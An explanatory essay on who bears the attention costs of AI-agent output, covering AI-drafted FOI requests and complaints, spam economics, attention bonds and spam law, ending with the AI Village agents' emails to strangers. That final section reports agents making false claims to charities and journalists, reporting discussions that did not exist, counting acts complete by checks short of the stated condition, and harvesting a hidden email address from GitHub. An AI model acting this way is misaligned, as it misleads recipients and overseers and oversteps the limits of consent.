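# Who bears the attention costs when AI agents produce output for other people

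## What output costs the people who receive it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or submitting code, rather than only answering its user. It acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. Agents can write emails, complaints, bug reports and research papers for almost nothing, but a recipient, who may not have asked for this output, then has to deal with it. The attention cost of the output is the time and effort the recipient spends on it, valued at what else they could have done with that time and effort.

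Suppose a resident of an English town wants to know what the council spent on resurfacing her street last year. She asks an agent to find out, and a minute later it has emailed the council a four-page request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to information that public bodies hold. The request asks for all contracts, invoices and correspondence on road maintenance since 2015, cites a ruling that does not exist, and claims a right that the Act does not grant. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, for officials who answer such requests, lists all of these faults.

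The officer who opens the email first screens it to decide whether it deserves more attention. She usually can't stop after two lines, as she could with her own post, because the ICO tells authorities that AI drafting does not make a request invalid and that they must respond to any request that meets the Act's formal requirements. So she reads four pages to find the one question about the street. Doctors' practices do similar work on complaints. In Medical Protection's *Medics seeing surge in AI-generated complaints, says indemnity body*, Pallavi Bradshaw, medical director of a body that defends doctors in legal disputes, described letters of seven pages or more that staff search to learn what the patient wants. Pulse Today, a magazine for British general practitioners, reported that legal threats can run to 25 pages and that practices have to sift them even when the claim has no merit.

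The next task is refuting, or establishing that a claim in the output is false. The officer can find a real ruling in a minute but needs longer to rule out an invented one, because a failed search doesn't prove that the ruling doesn't exist. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, told the radio station WCMU (2026) that she cannot prove that an article does not exist; she can only report that it is missing from where it ought to be. The problem is worse for archives, where a unique document may have no catalogue entry elsewhere to compare. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, according to Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, and some of those questions cite unique documents that the chatbot made up. Librarians can search Google Scholar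 for the exact title, but Information Today, a trade publication for librarians, warned that invented citations now appear there too.

Then the officer has to reply. The ICO advises the officer to correct the resident's misunderstanding politely, ask what she meant if the scope is unclear, and help her narrow a request that is too broad. If the resident passes this reply to her agent, the officer may get another long email and have to screen that too.

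The remaining work is to find the invoices and send the figure. Under British law, authorities value staff time for this work at £25 per person per hour, a rate that goes back to *The Freedom of Information and Data Protection (Appropriate Limit and Fees) Regulations* (2004). They may refuse a request that would cost more than £450 or £600, depending on the type of authority, which is equivalent to 18 or 24 hours of work. The ICO's *Charging a fee and cost limits* explains that the estimate may include only the time for checking whether the authority holds the information, locating it, retrieving it and extracting it. The estimate therefore leaves out the work that careless AI drafting adds most directly, such as reading four muddled pages and searching for a ruling that does not exist.

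The resident decided to send the request, and the council's staff did the work. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on someone other than the person who decided to act. Imposing an external cost is not always wrong. Parliament wanted officials to spend time answering the public, and a short, accurate request would also have taken staff time. The wasted hours were those staff spent on the other three and a half pages.

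### Why reading can cost more than writing

In a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information "consumes the attention of its recipients." He concluded that in a world rich in information, most of its cost falls on those who receive it. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they kept their subscription. A message that takes a lot of attention can still be worth reading if the reader gets more than that out of it. Unlike someone who receives an unsolicited email, Simon's friends had also chosen to receive the newspaper.

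In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim now known as Brandolini's law. It is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and the ratio varies enormously between kinds of claims. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that he reckoned had taken its maker 15 minutes, which is closer to a hundredfold than tenfold. Other claims are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but checking them takes one multiplication. The recipient is worst off when a claim is easy to make plausible and there is no quick way to test it.

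Recipients can also avoid the effort of refuting a doubtful email by deleting it, as most people do. Brandolini's asymmetry burdens those who can't do this, either because the law requires them to answer or because one of the messages might be true and important.

### When sending pays and when it is worthwhile

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2004), in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*, put the conflict between sender and recipient into a small model of a single email from a stranger. The message is worth s to the sender, who pays c_s to compose and send it. It is worth r to the recipient, who pays c_r to read and dispose of it. Either s or r may be negative. A self-interested sender sends when

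s > c_s

whereas sending is worthwhile for the two of them together only when

s + r > c_s + c_r.

The sender's condition contains neither r nor c_r, so it allows messages that cost the recipient far more than the sender gains. It can also rule out messages that would produce a net benefit overall. Suppose a resident could report a blocked drain. Writing the report would take $5 of her time and is worth $2 to her, while the council would spend $3 reading it and save $20 on flood damage. Together they would gain $14, but she does not write it. If an agent cuts her cost to ten cents, the report gets sent, and both she and the council are better off.

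Some unwanted messages meet the joint condition because the sender gains more than the recipient loses. Loder and colleagues give charities, political campaigns and people seeking interviews as examples. A perfect spam filter would block these messages, and the net gain would be lost. The recipient may still object that the sender's gain doesn't make up for their own loss, and adding the two together does assume that it could. Loder and colleagues proposed making the sender compensate the recipient through a deposit called an attention bond.

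Neither party can simply apply the joint condition, because in the model the sender never learns r, and the recipient learns it only after incurring c_r to read the message.

A larger example shows how much the two conditions can differ. A company emails 10,000 people at $0.001 a message, for $10 in total. Each recipient spends 30 seconds reading, which is worth 25 cents at $30 an hour, or $2,500 for all of them. Twenty people buy, which brings the company $400 and leaves the buyers $200 better off.

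| | Sender | Recipients | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| Cost | $10 | $2,500 | $2,510 |
| Net | +$390 | −$2,300 | −$1,910 |

The company needs only one sale in 10,000 to cover its costs. If each sale is worth $30 to buyer and seller combined, the mailing needs 84 sales in 10,000 to be worthwhile overall. Anywhere between those two figures, the company makes a profit but the mailing is a net loss for everyone combined.

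Better targeting would help, but the company has no reason to pay for it. If it mailed only the 1,000 most likely buyers and still made 15 of the 20 sales, sender and recipients together would gain $199 instead of losing $1,910. But the company's own profit would fall from $390 to $299, so it mails all 10,000.

The people who lose also have little incentive to object, since each of the 9,980 who do not buy loses only 25 cents. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attention Economy* gives an older version of this calculation: if 100 million people each take one second to delete a spam message, they lose about 700 working weeks in total.

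The mailing would break even if recipients could dismiss the company's email in about seven seconds on average and the same 20 still bought. How fast recipients can screen messages therefore matters as much as how many they receive, and agents affect both.

### What agents change

Bulk email was cheap long before language models, but only if everyone got the same text. Writing each message individually, at five minutes each and the same $30 an hour, would have cost the company above $25,000 to earn $400. Agents bring the cost of an individually written message down towards that of a copy, so many messages that used to fail the sender's condition now pass it.

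Making requests easier increased their number before AI was involved. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an app for requesting municipal services in Boston that led to 33% more reports. It notes that individuals do not calculate s and c_s, but that the model often describes what happens across a population. The paper also identifies 84 surges in demand on public services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. The number of requests had grown in 60% of the cases, the requests had become longer or more complex in 90%, and both had happened in half. In nearly all the cases an AI system wrote the text and a person handled the rest of the process by hand, so fully autonomous agents are not yet the main source of the work. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’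 of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports a similar "wave" of comments and complaints at Newport City Council in Wales.

This evidence shows that many officials see a change and blame AI for it. It does not measure how much AI contributed, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that it does. Some of the volume figures began to rise before the release of ChatGPT. The 90% figure may also overstate the role of length, because officials can recognise AI more easily in a rambling letter than in a short web form. Length still matters, though. When people wrote without AI, a longer letter meant more work for both the writer and the reader. AI has removed most of that extra work for the writer but not for the reader. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

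Agents also tailor each message to its recipient. The Next Web's *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, an article from the sales-outreach firm Belkins, describes agents that research a company, write to a named buyer about its latest funding round and schedule the follow-ups. A message that mentions the reader's own work probably takes longer to dismiss than a form letter, which is recognizable from the first line, and this raises c_r. Across more than 7.5 million cold emails that Belkins analysed from 2025, the reply rate fell from 0.50% in the first half of the year to 0.40% in the second. The data come from a vendor, and the article acknowledges that the fall may have other causes, such as the season or the economy.

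The third change is that recipients can no longer tell how much effort went into a message. A specific, well-formed letter used to suggest that its writer had spent an evening on it and so presumably meant it. Economists call such a clue a signal when it is harder for low-quality senders to produce. Marcyk told WCMU that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a citation somebody sent her existed, even if it was hard to get hold of. Now she has to check. Honest senders are worse off too, since a careful letter looks much like one that took ten seconds.

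Effort was never a fair test of seriousness, though, because it came more easily to people with free time, education and confidence with official prose. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, argues that the effort involved has long limited planning objections, information requests and letters to elected representatives by putting off people who found the process slow or thought it needed expertise. Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, likewise listed people who struggle to write a formal complaint among those who gain most from AI. Some of the officer's new messages are reports of blocked drains that nobody used to send, and she has to read the messages to find out which ones.

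Recipients can use AI as well. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by bringing in AI tools, and the ICO suggests using them to sort incoming requests, search records and draft replies. Simon argued in 1971 that any such system relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An agent meets this test if it reduces a resident's four pages to one question about a street, but not if it replies with four pages of its own, which the resident then has to read.

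## Commercial email spam and the attempts to price it

Commercial email spam is decades older than AI agents, so researchers have had time to measure its revenue and its costs. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people lost roughly $100 for every dollar that spam brought in. They call this the externality ratio, and they estimate that it is higher for spam than for car theft.

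Most of the cost is people's time. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*, an article about the paper, puts the direct cost to email users at $14 billion to $18 billion. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a blog post by someone who had discussed the paper at a conference, explains that this part of the estimate multiplies the number of spam emails that get past filters each day by the cost of dealing with one. The post gives that number as 900,000, which must be a slip, because each email would then have cost its reader more than $40. If the number was 900 million, each email cost about four cents, which is five seconds of a reader's time at $30 an hour. The total therefore depends heavily on how quickly people recognise spam.

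The ratio is rough in other ways too. It compares worldwide revenue with costs in the United States alone, so a worldwide ratio would be higher. Revenue also overstates what spammers gained, since they had expenses. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out any benefit buyers got from their purchases, and Digitopoly reports revenue of around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67.

### What one campaign earned

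The revenue estimate relies on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of them. When an order to advertise an online pharmacy came through, they changed the link to point to their own copy of the pharmacy's website. Storm still sent the same spam to the same people, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless site that recorded the visit and showed an error message at the checkout.

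Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, Storm's computers were instructed to send 347.6 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million. The site received 10,522 visits, excluding automated ones, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, in all but one case a male-enhancement product. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails, and just under $8 of revenue per million.

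Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole campaign probably brought in around $7,000 a day. Hiring another spammer to send 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate, about ten times the value of the observed sales. The researchers suspected that the pill sellers also ran the botnet, and that their margins were thin enough for better defences to hurt them.

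The experiment could not show whether the 28 visitors would have completed their purchases or bought again. It also covered only one pharmacy campaign, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against assuming the same sales rate elsewhere.

They did not measure recipients' time, but the sales were so small that very little reading would outweigh them. If an hour is worth $30, the $2,731.88 in sales equals 91 hours. If people need five seconds to recognise and delete such an email, they would spend 91 hours on about 66,000 of the 82.7 million, or one in 1,260.

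### Filtering

The share of spam that people saw depended on their filters. Kanich and colleagues set up test accounts, where about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail. About one in 760 got past a commercial filter in their own department.

Some filters check the content of a message. They apply fixed rules, learn which words are typical of spam, or block a message once enough other users have reported it. Others check where a message came from. Of the Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of these were already listed when their orders arrived, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

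Filters let some spam through and block some legitimate email, and the sender of a blocked message may never find out. Spammers also adapt by varying the text, moving to newly hijacked computers and sending more. If a filter stops four messages in five, a spammer can reach the same number of people by sending five times as many, which costs the spammer little but leaves mail providers with five times as much spam to process. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012), in *Using uncensored communication channels to divert spam traffic*, argue that filters need constant new investment because advances in technology keep making them cheaper to evade.

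### Charging the sender in computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that the sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before an email gets through. The puzzle would be moderately hard to solve but easy to check. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the computer runs the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number through a function whose output looks random. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. The recipient's computer checks the answer by running the function once. Since the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer needs a new solution for each recipient. A ten-second puzzle would hardly bother someone who sends 60 emails a day, but it would limit a computer running around the clock to 8,640 emails a day.

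Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They started with a spammer who buys computers that each cost less than a dollar a day to run, and who wants a dollar of daily profit from each. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return. At that price, 2,000 emails bring in two dollars, so the puzzle must take 43 seconds to keep each computer below 2,000 emails a day. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so most people would stay well under the limit.

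A spammer who hijacks other people's computers doesn't pay for the machines or the electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such computers. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzles would have to limit each computer to 250 emails a day, so the puzzle for each email would have to take 346 seconds, or almost six minutes.

Many ordinary senders would have exceeded that limit. In records from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that only 1.56% of senders exceeded 250 emails a day, but 13% sent more than 11 in an hour, about the same rate. People send most of their email when they are at work, while a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all night. According to the internet policy site CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

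*Spamalytics* casts some doubt on the first half of this argument. Laurie and Clayton assumed that 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, about 370 times the rate measured for Storm's pharmacy. A spammer earning $8 per million emails would have to send about 125,000 a day from each computer to cover a dollar of running costs, and a puzzle that took one second per email would prevent that. Laurie and Clayton's point about hijacked computers doesn't depend on the rate of sales, though, and Storm is an example of the hijacking they feared.

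Later proposals tried to reduce the burden on honest senders. Camp and Liu's scheme, described on CircleID, combined puzzles with a record of each computer's past behaviour, because a computer that suddenly starts sending email is nearly always sending spam. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring puzzles only for messages that a filter already suspects. Both ideas might help, but they depend on telling good senders from bad ones, which puzzles were supposed to make unnecessary.

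Loder and colleagues object to requiring the same payment or amount of computation for every message, because the requirement doesn't depend on what a message is worth to the recipient. It stops useful messages that matter little to their senders, such as a report of a blocked drain, and lets through useless ones that earn their senders enough. The computation also doesn't benefit the recipient, who still has to read whatever gets through.

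### How an attention bond works

The earlier example, in which a company emailed 10,000 people and made 20 sales, shows how the deposit that Loder and colleagues proposed would work. Suppose each recipient now asks strangers for a 50-cent deposit.

1. The company sends its email. The recipient's mail server does not find the company on her list of known senders, so it holds the message back and asks for the bond.
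2. The company deposits 50 cents with an escrow service, a third party that holds the money, and the service confirms this to the server.
3. The server delivers the email.
4. The recipient reads it and decides whether to keep the 50 cents. If she does nothing, the money goes back to the company after a set time.
5. If she wants to hear from the company again, she adds it to her list, and its later messages need no bond.

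Suppose buyers return the company's money and half of the other recipients keep it. Each uninterested recipient then costs the company 25 cents on average, which is what her time was worth. The company can still email all 10,000 people, or it can email only the 1,000 most likely buyers and make 15 sales.

| | Email 10,000 people | Email 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit without bonds | $390 | $299 |
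| Company's profit with bonds | −$2,105 | $53 |
| Recipients' net gain without bonds | −$2,300 | −$100 |
| Recipients' net gain with bonds | $195 | $146 |

The company would email everyone if there were no bonds, but bonds make the smaller mailing its only profitable choice. The smaller mailing also leaves the recipients better off as a group. Nobody has to classify the message in advance, because the company already has some idea of who might be interested and the bond gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

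Loder and colleagues also worked out how large a bond a recipient would choose. Let φ be the bond and p the probability that she keeps it, so that a message costs its sender an extra pφ on average. Suppose the gains to senders are spread evenly between zero and 40 cents, after the cost of sending, and that the average message leaves the recipient 20 cents worse off. Her best choice is half the difference between the largest sender's gain and her own average gain:

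pφ = ½ × (40 − (−20)) = 30 cents.

A charge of 20 cents, which just covers the recipient's average loss per message, is best for her and the senders together. But like a monopolist, she does best for herself by charging more. At 30 cents she makes 10 cents on each message, but she turns away senders who would have gained between 20 and 30 cents and could have compensated her in full.

### Why it might beat a perfect filter

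Loder and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that costs nothing and blocks exactly the messages that aren't worth the recipient's time. If every message in this example costs her 20 cents, the filter blocks them all and nobody gains. A 20-cent charge lets through the half of the messages that are worth more than 20 cents to their senders. The recipient breaks even, and those senders gain an average of ten cents each.

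The filter works better than a bond when most messages from strangers are welcome, because it delivers them without charge, while a bond deters some of their senders. Loder and colleagues accept this, and their case for the bond is strongest when an inbox is full of unwanted messages from senders who have plenty to gain.

It also assumes that recipients won't abuse their power to keep the money, though they have an obvious reason to. Someone who buys from the company can keep its 50 cents as well. If all 1,000 recipients of the smaller mailing kept the money, the company would pay $500 in bonds to earn $300, so it would stop writing and the buyers would lose their bargains. But no single buyer could prevent that by returning her own bond. People might also set up email addresses just to collect bonds. Abuse is probably less of a problem in the business contacts the scheme is meant to encourage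 than in one-off requests, because recipients have some reason to be fair to a sender they hope to hear from again.

A more serious worry is that a criminal could hijack someone's computer, make it send bonded emails to his own addresses, and keep the owner's money. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that malicious software might transfer money without the owner's knowledge and say the system would need careful design to prevent this.

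Bonds also favour people with money. Fifty cents matters little to a mortgage broker, but it may stop a student from asking a researcher a good question, much as a submission fee can discourage an author without funding. Loder and colleagues concede that some cautious senders won't write even when the recipient would value the message, and they doubt that bonds suit tip lines or enquiry addresses. They suggest that recipients who want such messages could put up money themselves. In the earlier drain example, the resident lost $3 by writing a report that was worth $17 to the council after its own costs. If the council offered her $4, she would write it and both would gain, but the offer would also attract false reports from people who wanted the money.

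### Why paid email did not spread

Chiao and MacKie-Mason describe some schemes that charged for email. In 2003 the Korean web portal Daum began charging about 0.8 cents a message to anyone who sent more than 1,000 a day, with discounts for senders whose messages were rated useful by users. Spam fell by about 40% from its peak in the half-year around the change, though it's unclear how much of the fall the charge caused. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo announced preferential treatment for companies that paid between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message. None of these schemes paid recipients for their attention, and ordinary email is still free to send.

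A bond is harder to introduce than a fee that one provider can impose on large senders. A recipient who demands bonds before most people have escrow accounts will miss messages she wants, and senders have little reason to open accounts before recipients demand bonds. Chiao and MacKie-Mason add that people are used to free email and that there was no widespread system for very small payments. Agents could post and return the bonds, but senders and recipients would still have to join at roughly the same time.

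### A separate folder for advertisements

Chiao and MacKie-Mason propose reducing what spammers can earn from ordinary inboxes instead of raising their costs. Email providers would offer an open channel, such as a separate folder, and deliver any message labelled as an advertisement there without filtering it. People who wanted advertisements would look in the folder, and everyone else would ignore it. Advertisers would no longer have to disguise their messages, so these would be cheaper to send and more informative. Once willing buyers had moved to the folder, spam in the main inbox would earn too little to be worth sending.

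In their model this is a stable outcome. If all the advertisers use the folder, anyone who wants advertisements does best to open it, and if all those people open it, advertisers have no reason to pay to evade filters. But the present situation is stable too, because nobody gains from using a folder that everyone else ignores. NetEase, then China's largest email provider, introduced something very similar in late 2009. Chiao and MacKie-Mason cite it as evidence that the idea is feasible, but they don't report how it affected spam.

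Storm's pharmacy fits the theory quite well, since nearly all its buyers wanted the same kind of product and it depended on very few of them. The proposal works less well for advertising meant to persuade people to buy things they weren't looking for. These people won't open the folder, so advertisers still have to reach them in their inboxes. Chiao and MacKie-Mason suggest that competition from cheaper sellers in the folder might make this unprofitable, but they do not model it formally. Most unsolicited sales email to businesses is this kind of advertising, so the folder would probably do little to reduce it.

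### What the law requires

The main American spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act, was signed in December 2003 and lets companies send commercial email without asking first. Senders must identify themselves accurately, avoid misleading subject lines, make clear that the message is an advertisement and give a postal address. They must also offer a way to opt out and honor opt-out requests within ten business days. The Federal Trade Commission, state authorities and internet providers can enforce the Act in court, but ordinary recipients cannot sue under it.

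Loder and colleagues expected the Act to struggle because enforcement is expensive and many spammers are abroad. They quote Timothy Muris, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said he would advise consumers not to waste their time on a proposed do-not-email registry, because senders who ignored existing laws would ignore the registry too.

In the European Union, by contrast, a company generally needs a person's consent before it sends her marketing by email, under Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive. It may email existing customers about similar products if it gives them an easy way to refuse, both when it collects their address and in every message. The consent rule protects individuals, but member states decide how far to protect companies and other organisations, so the rules on business email differ between countries. The General Data Protection Regulation also lets people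 object at any time to the use of their personal data for direct marketing.

Both sets of rules cover messages that an agent writes one at a time, so a company whose agent writes 500 different sales emails has sent 500 commercial messages. CAN-SPAM classifies an email by its primary purpose, not by the number of copies sent, and has no exception for email between businesses. In 2021, in a case about advertisements displayed in users' inboxes, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it did not matter whether an advertiser addressed one identified person or many people at random.

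Even so, the American rule gives recipients little protection against agents. Opting out stops further email from one company, but every other company may still write. If agents make it easy for 1,000 firms to research the same buyer and write to her, she can receive 1,000 lawful emails and have to opt out 1,000 times. The European consent rule avoids this where it applies and the authorities enforce it. Neither rule is aimed at messages that promote nothing, such as requests for advice, however many an agent sends.

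### Sales email written by agents

Agents remove several of the clues that content filters use. Storm's computers wrote their emails by filling gaps in templates with words from lists, so the messages differed in detail but shared a structure that a filter can learn to recognise from enough examples. An agent can write each email from scratch, in fluent English and about the recipient's own company, which leaves much less repeated text to find. User reports also become less useful for blocking particular texts, because the next person receives a different one.

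Filters can still use information about the sender, such as its domain's history, how many messages it sends and how often recipients report them. Since 2024 Google has required senders of about 5,000 or more emails a day to personal Gmail accounts to prove which domain they come from, offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing messages and keep reported spam below 0.3%. These rules don't depend on an email's wording, so agents cannot get around them by rewriting the message. But a company can spread its email across several domains to keep each one below 5,000 a day, and many people delete unwanted email without reporting it.

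Researchers have better evidence on how much spam AI writes than on whether AI has increased the total. A team from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models wrote about half of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025. The team trained its detectors assuming that people wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimate doesn't show that spammers sent more, since they may have used models to rewrite what they would have sent anyway. It also excludes email that Barracuda didn't detect as spam, which would include the best-tailored sales messages.

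Cost affects which companies will use agents to write individual emails. Suppose researching and writing each one costs a tenth of a cent. A million would then cost $1,000, far more than the $8 that Storm's pharmacy earned per million, so a pill seller would do better to keep using templates. A software company that makes $5,000 on each sale would cover its costs with one sale for every five million emails. If each recipient spent 30 seconds reading, those five million emails would take up $1.25 million worth of their time. If the company were charged an average of 25 cents an email, it would need one sale for every 20,000 emails.

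## The AI Village agents that emailed strangers

In late 2025, a group of AI agents wrote hundreds of emails to strangers, although they had nothing to sell. The agents belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment that the American non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer and Gmail account, and that they all share a group chat. Sage's staff usually set a new goal each week and rarely intervene, because they want to see what the agents do by themselves.

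### Emails to charities and journalists

On 20 October 2025 Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1, one of several agents running on Anthropic models, built a website to help people find out which benefits they could claim. Reddit blocked the agents from advertising it there, so they turned to email. They contacted more than 50 organisations in a day, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), an AI-written summary on Sage's website. The next day they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines. In November the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts.

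Sage published its own account that month, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* Within two weeks, four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. The agents invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

The worst false claims were about Heifer International, the only charity that gave a real answer, which had turned the agents down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had at least looked at the website, and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". Later emails claimed that Heifer had tested the tool, then that it had adopted it. Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", even though its own memory file still recorded the refusal. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an email claiming that Heifer was using the tool to check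 the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

A charity could delete such an email in seconds, but a conscientious one might have asked Heifer whether the claim was true, which would also have taken up time for Heifer's staff.

### How an agent came to thank Rob Pike

On 22 December Sage asked the agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. Under the instructions, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces, an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated. Several agents decided to send thank-you emails to well-known programmers.

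One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the usual way of encoding text on the internet. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison used the Village's logs to reconstruct what happened.

At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's email address. It had looked up a change to Go's code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and added ".patch" to the end of the page's web address. GitHub then displays the change as plain text with the author's email address, even if the author's profile hides it. The agent wrote a six-paragraph thank-you email and had sent it by 18:43.

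It then went through a checklist the agents called "Law M". It had clicked Send, Gmail had displayed "Message sent", the Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59, and the new email was at the top. The agent declared the act complete. These checks could show only that the email had been sent, not whether Pike appreciated it, which was Sage's condition for counting it.

Pike was the third person the agent emailed in half an hour, after Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created programming languages. The agent considered Brendan Eich and Linus Torvalds for its fourth email. According to AI Digest, another agent had emailed both of them the day before.

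By the end of Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness and received one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. These figures come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain mistakes. The 157 acts probably include some that weren't emails to strangers, since the agents also thanked one another.

### The complaints and the new rules

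Pike responded with a furious post on Bluesky, accusing the people behind AI of wrecking the planet and society and then having their machines thank him for striving for simpler software. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov wrote to the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this as a group.

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Some had already started preparing changes to other people's software instead, and within 40 minutes he ruled out uninvited code and comments on GitHub too. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric" kindness and built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form, but he had not done so by the end of the day.

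Sage soon stopped relying on the instruction alone. In March 2026 it invited the agents to contact AI agents elsewhere. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) describes them opening more than 20 discussions on the GitHub pages of other agent projects within half an hour, though some of the discussions they reported did not exist. This was not clearly a breach, because Sage had asked for contact with agents, but people run those projects and may well have had to read the messages.

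In April, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, Sage gave the agents a tool for requesting approval before they contacted anyone uninvited. An agent now has to submit the recipient and the text, and Sage approves the message only if it expects the recipient to find it substantially valuable. Binksmith explains that the agents had often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or had not considered the question. He doesn't report how often they broke the December instruction. The new rule also relies on the agents' obedience, because they keep their Gmail accounts and could still send a message that Sage had refused.

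### Whether the harm was only a few minutes

Binksmith replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, and a simple calculation supports this. If all 157 acts were emails and each took a minute to read, recipients spent just over two and a half hours in total reading them, worth $79 at $30 an hour.

The emails probably cost more to send than to read. Binksmith estimated in June 2026 that the Village cost around $10,000 a month, when more than 15 agents were each running for 20 hours a week. That is at most about $8 an hour per agent. Opus 4.5 sent its Christmas emails about a quarter of an hour apart, so at similar prices each would have cost Sage about $2, compared with 50 cents for a minute of the recipient's time. A 50-cent attention bond might not have changed much, because Sage was paying to see what the agents would do and could have treated the bonds as another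 cost of the experiment.

The reading time would add up if many people ran such experiments, because agents are likely to choose the same recipients. Models can name famous programmers, and an agent told to thank somebody would probably pick one of them over someone obscure. If 1,000 people gave their agents this goal and each agent emailed Pike, he would need almost 17 hours to read the emails at one minute each.

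Pike did not complain about lost time, though. In the terms of Loder and colleagues' model, the email had a negative value to him even before counting the effort of reading it. Willison argues that thanks from an AI system cannot feel meaningful. The reply from the chair-caning business suggests that some people do like receiving such thanks, but his point explains much of the anger. A thank-you letter is worth having largely because somebody thought your work deserved their time. Nobody at Sage had chosen to thank Pike, and the agent that did choose him was working through a numbered list. Sonnet 4.5 similarly imitated personal interest when it emailed game journalists, telling one gaming channel that it had been following the channel "for years".

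The email to Pike included a notice that conversations with the agent are published online by default, so a reply would have become part of a public experiment he had never agreed to join. The agent had also taken his address from a record of his work on Go, where it was included to identify who had made a change. These are stronger objections about consent than the fact that Pike hadn't asked for the email. People write to strangers they admire without permission, and few would want to forbid it.

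Some of the agents tried to be considerate. GPT-5.2, which ran on an OpenAI model, sent a thank-you email to The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers computing skills, with "no reply needed" in the subject line. This probably saved staff the few minutes they might have spent on a polite reply. They still had to notice the email and decide whether to open it, and several people may have done so because it went to a team address. The phrase also made the agent less likely to find out whether anyone appreciated the email. That would not matter if success were measured by emails sent, but Sage had asked for confirmation from the recipient.

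### Who should decide to contact a stranger

Willison objected that Sage let agents email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. He argued that taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". He expected agents to make mistakes, and thought Sage's account of the autumn emails missed the point by concentrating on those. His objection also applies to the seven emails from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Sage judged truthful, because nobody had reviewed them either.

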